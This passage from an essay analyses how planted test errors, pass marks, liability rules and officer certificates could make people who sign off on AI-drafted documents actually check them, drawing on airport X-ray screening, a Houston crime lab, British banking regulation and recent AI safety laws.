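Airports have the same problem in an extreme form, because almost no passenger carries a bomb. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Many countries therefore require a system that projects a picture of a gun or explosive onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test.

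Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied why planting errors helps. Students searched screens full of letter-like shapes for a rare T or O. In one experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students faced no penalty for a miss, so planted errors can raise d as well as give people a reason to look.

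The improvement was narrow, however. In an experiment where every planted target was of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned what to look for but had not become more thorough. On screens with no target, students inspected about the same number of shapes whether or not the experiment used planted targets (16.8 out of 24 with them, 16.5 without), but with planted targets they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often. If a hospital plants only misspelled drug names in AI-drafted replies, its doctors may get better at noticing those errors and still miss a sick child.

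Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged 34% to be artificial or implausible, for instance because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto a bag. Screeners at the airport normally caught 88% of the test images, but they may catch fewer real weapons, which lack these clues.

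### What a planted error is worth

Suppose that an employer plants a serious error in one document in 50 and charges the signer $20,000 for missing it. The employer knows where the error is, so it catches every miss. Checking then gains the signer a further

0.02 × 0.7 × $20,000 = $280

on top of the $70 from real errors. The total, $350, exceeds the $300 cost, so the signer should check. The signer can't tell which documents contain a planted error, so they have to check them all.

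Planting an error in 10% of documents and charging $4,000 gives the same gain, since 0.1 × 0.7 × $4,000 is also $280. The smaller penalty is easier to impose, and frequent tests measure sooner how well someone checks. But the employer has to prepare 100 errors per thousand documents instead of 20, and the signer spends a tenth of their time on tests.

Neither penalty is realistic as a fine, because even a signer who checks every document will miss 30% of the planted errors. For each thousand documents, that is six misses at $20,000 each or 30 at $4,000 each, which comes to $120,000 either way. Hardly anyone would take the job without a large rise in pay.

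A pass mark would be fairer. If an employer plants 20 errors a year and requires the signer to find at least ten, a signer who checks everything passes about 98% of the time, while one who checks nothing finds none and fails. A signer who fails could be suspended from signing. American airport screeners who find less than a target share of the test images in a month must already retrain, and Riz à Porta and colleagues report that European rules also require screeners who fall short to pass a test before they resume screening.

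Retraining is a mild penalty, but it may be enough for someone on a salary. In the example, the signer bears the whole $300 cost of the check. A baggage screener loses no money by studying a bag carefully, because the employer pays for the time. An employer that gives its signers time to check AI-written work, and doesn't count how many pieces they approve, has already removed most of c, so the penalty for missing a planted error only has to outweigh the boredom of checking.

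### Test cases in a crime laboratory

Documents are harder to fake than X-ray images, but a crime laboratory in Houston has tested its analysts with invented cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how quality staff secretly added these cases to the ordinary work, using blood samples, drugs or fingerprints for which they knew the correct result. By 2018 they aimed for invented cases to make up 5% of the caseload. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so announced tests can overstate their accuracy.

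Between 2015 and 2018 the laboratory completed 901 test cases, and analysts recognised only 51 of them as tests. They spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who spotted a test and charged $1 for a wrong guess.

Hundl and colleagues counted all 901 cases as satisfactory, so their results can't show whether the tests improved accuracy. The tests did reveal faults in procedure. In one drug case, both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the laboratory added another check. Hundl and colleagues estimate that running the programme takes at least two full-time staff.

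An employer could plant errors in AI-written work more easily, since software can change a dose or a date in a finished draft. But a wrong dose in a real letter can hurt someone, unlike a test image of a gun on an X-ray screen, so the software would have to hold each signed document until it had restored the correct text. The software would also have to keep running. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no test-image results in fiscal 2013, and officials said this was partly because they had switched the images off on new X-ray machines.

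### Cheaper checks

A tool that brought the cost of the check below $70 would make the planted errors unnecessary. The best tools for this do the searching and leave the judgement to the signer. For example, an AI system can link each figure in a draft to the line it came from, so the signer sees the source at a glance instead of searching for ten minutes.

Other tools reduce the amount that people check. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides*, software sorted cervical smears and marked nearly 70% of them as normal. Human readers agreed on 98.27% of those 29,625 slides but saw uncertain or low-grade abnormalities in about 510 of them (1.72%). If a laboratory let its staff skip every slide the software marked as normal, they would have far fewer slides to read, but nobody would check those 510.

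That sort of tool also changes q. If software catches half the errors before the document reaches the signer, the value of the signer's own check falls from $70 to $35, so the check has to cost less than $35 to be worth doing. The remaining errors are likely to be the ones that software can't detect.

### Signing for the process

Once a system produces thousands of documents a day, no company can afford to have a person check each one. Someone can still sign for the process that produces them, certifying that the company tested the system, samples its output and corrects the faults it finds.

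The checking condition is easier to meet for a process, because one fault can affect thousands of documents and so is harder to hide. Suppose a drafting system has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in any quarter, and a review finds half of these faults. If the manager who signed has a 50% chance of losing $500,000 over an undetected fault, a quarterly review is worth $6,250 to that manager. These figures are also invented, but they show how a manager could afford one review of the system in place of thousands of document checks that would cost too much.

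The disadvantage is that a manager can truthfully certify a good process that still lets an individual error through. The certificate can also become so general that nothing would make it false, as with officers' certificates that rest on a file of vague assurances from subordinates.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has made senior managers at British banks personally responsible for processes. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had known they would not be punished for what they could not see, and had "promptly donned the blindfolds". To address this, the regime requires each senior manager to have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager under a negligence standard, for failing to take reasonable steps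 to prevent it.

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, as section 11 of the Securities Act does on signers. It dropped that rule in May 2016, two months after the regime began, and the regulator must now prove that the manager's steps were inadequate.

Public penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case concerned his own conduct, so regulators would not have needed a map of responsibilities to bring it.

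The case of Carlos Abarca is closer to the problem of AI-produced work. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers' records to a new computer system in April 2018 and left many customers unable to use their accounts. A sister company had built the system and confirmed in writing that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 after finding that he had relied on that confirmation without doing enough to test it. Together with the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, it had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

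A manager who approves an AI system on its supplier's assurance could face the same criticism. But one fine of that size in the regime's first seven years is a weak threat. In a Prudential Regulation Authority survey published in 2020, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is better evidence that managers noticed the rules than that they found more faults, because the firms were answering their own regulator and nobody has compared similar banks with and without the regime.

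### Mark Zuckerberg's certificates

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The new order also requires Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its compliance officers to sign separate certificates. Every quarter they certify that the company's privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and every year they certify that the company complies with the whole order. The FTC warned that anyone who signed a false certificate could face civil and criminal penalties. An outside assessor also reviews the programme.

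In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, now called Meta, of breaking the new order and cited gaps that the assessor had found in the privacy programme. Meta disputed the accusations. The FTC does not appear to have accused Zuckerberg of signing a false certificate.

The certificates did not prevent a serious dispute about whether the programme worked. They may still have made Zuckerberg ask more questions, but only the company's internal records could show that. The assessor's findings are more useful to outsiders because the FTC can compare them with the signed certificates.

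### What AI developers have to sign

The main American rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, do not require a named officer to certify that a model is safe or that the company has followed its own safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework and report serious incidents, and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company rather than an officer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

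The heads of six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, but it does not make their signatures depend on checking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, none of which requires an officer to certify anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The leaders signed promises about future conduct without vouching for completed work, and their signatures carry no penalty.

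The accord contains most of what an officer would need to sign a process certificate responsibly. It resembles Sarbanes–Oxley's system of controls, auditor and board committee, but without the certificate.

New York's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers offer a model. The state's Department of Financial Services, which will also house the office that oversees the RAISE Act, requires these companies to file an annual statement signed by both the chief executive and the head of information security. The signers certify that the company materially complied with the rules during the past year, or admit that it did not and say what it will fix. The company must keep the supporting evidence for five years. The option to admit a failure is valuable because it lets an officer who finds a problem sign truthfully without holding up the business. But when the department has found these statements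 false, it has mainly penalised the companies rather than the officers. In 2021, for example, the broker National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million.

### Signers who cannot judge the work

A penalty can't make signers find errors they don't have the skill to see. The medical referees who passed Harold Shipman's cremation forms had spent their careers in child health. As AI takes on harder work, more signers may lack the expertise to check it, and heavier liability would frighten them without helping them find errors.

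Planting errors in the work partly solves this, because it measures d directly. An employer can test people this way before letting them sign, as airports test screeners, and withdraw the right to sign from those who find too few of the errors. If even the best available people miss most of them, nobody should ask for a signature stating that the work is correct. The signer could instead certify something they can judge, such as which tests the work passed.

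### Employers who pay the fine, or pass on the blame

An employer that promises to cover the signer's losses reduces L, the signer's own loss, to almost nothing. This can still work, because the employer then bears the loss and controls how much time the signer has to check. It fails when the employer gains more from speed than it expects to lose from errors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority bans firms from paying fines that it imposes on their staff, although an employer could get around this by raising a manager's salary.

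The opposite danger is that the signer can become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its oversight of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

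Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed her to intervene. Making both the signer and the employer liable would address this better than making only one of them liable. A law could also hold only the employer liable if it exceeded the daily limit, withheld the source documents or overruled the signer's refusal to sign.

### Careful people who refuse the job

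Under strict liability, a signer who checks a thousand documents a year in the example still has about a 6% chance of losing $500,000, because the check misses 30% of errors. A cautious person may refuse to sign, leaving the work to people who haven't thought about the risk or have little to lose. Some lawyers similarly dropped claims they believed in under the 1983 version of Rule 11.

A negligence standard and a pass mark that allows occasional misses both reduce the problem. Some refusals to sign are also useful. If no competent engineer will seal a design at the speed and price that a firm offers, the firm learns that it hasn't allowed enough time or money for a check.

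### Checks that use up the time AI saves

If AI saves $1,000 of drafting time per document, a $300 check still leaves most of the saving, but if it saves only $200, the check costs more than the AI saves. Some uses probably save too little to cover full checking. In the New York University study, AI drafts saved doctors about 20 seconds a message, so about 20 more seconds of careful reading would cancel the saving.

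Skipping checks doesn't save money overall if the resulting errors cost other people more than the checks would have. But checking everything can be wasteful. At q = 0.002 and d = 0.7, a thousand checks cost $300,000 and find 1.4 errors, or about $214,000 per error found. That is far too much to spend on routine letters in which the worst mistake would cost someone $1,000, so auditing a sample makes more sense.

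If an error in a document would cause $500,000 of harm, the same $300 check prevents $700 of harm on average. It saves the signer only $70, because signers pay for just one in ten of the errors they miss.
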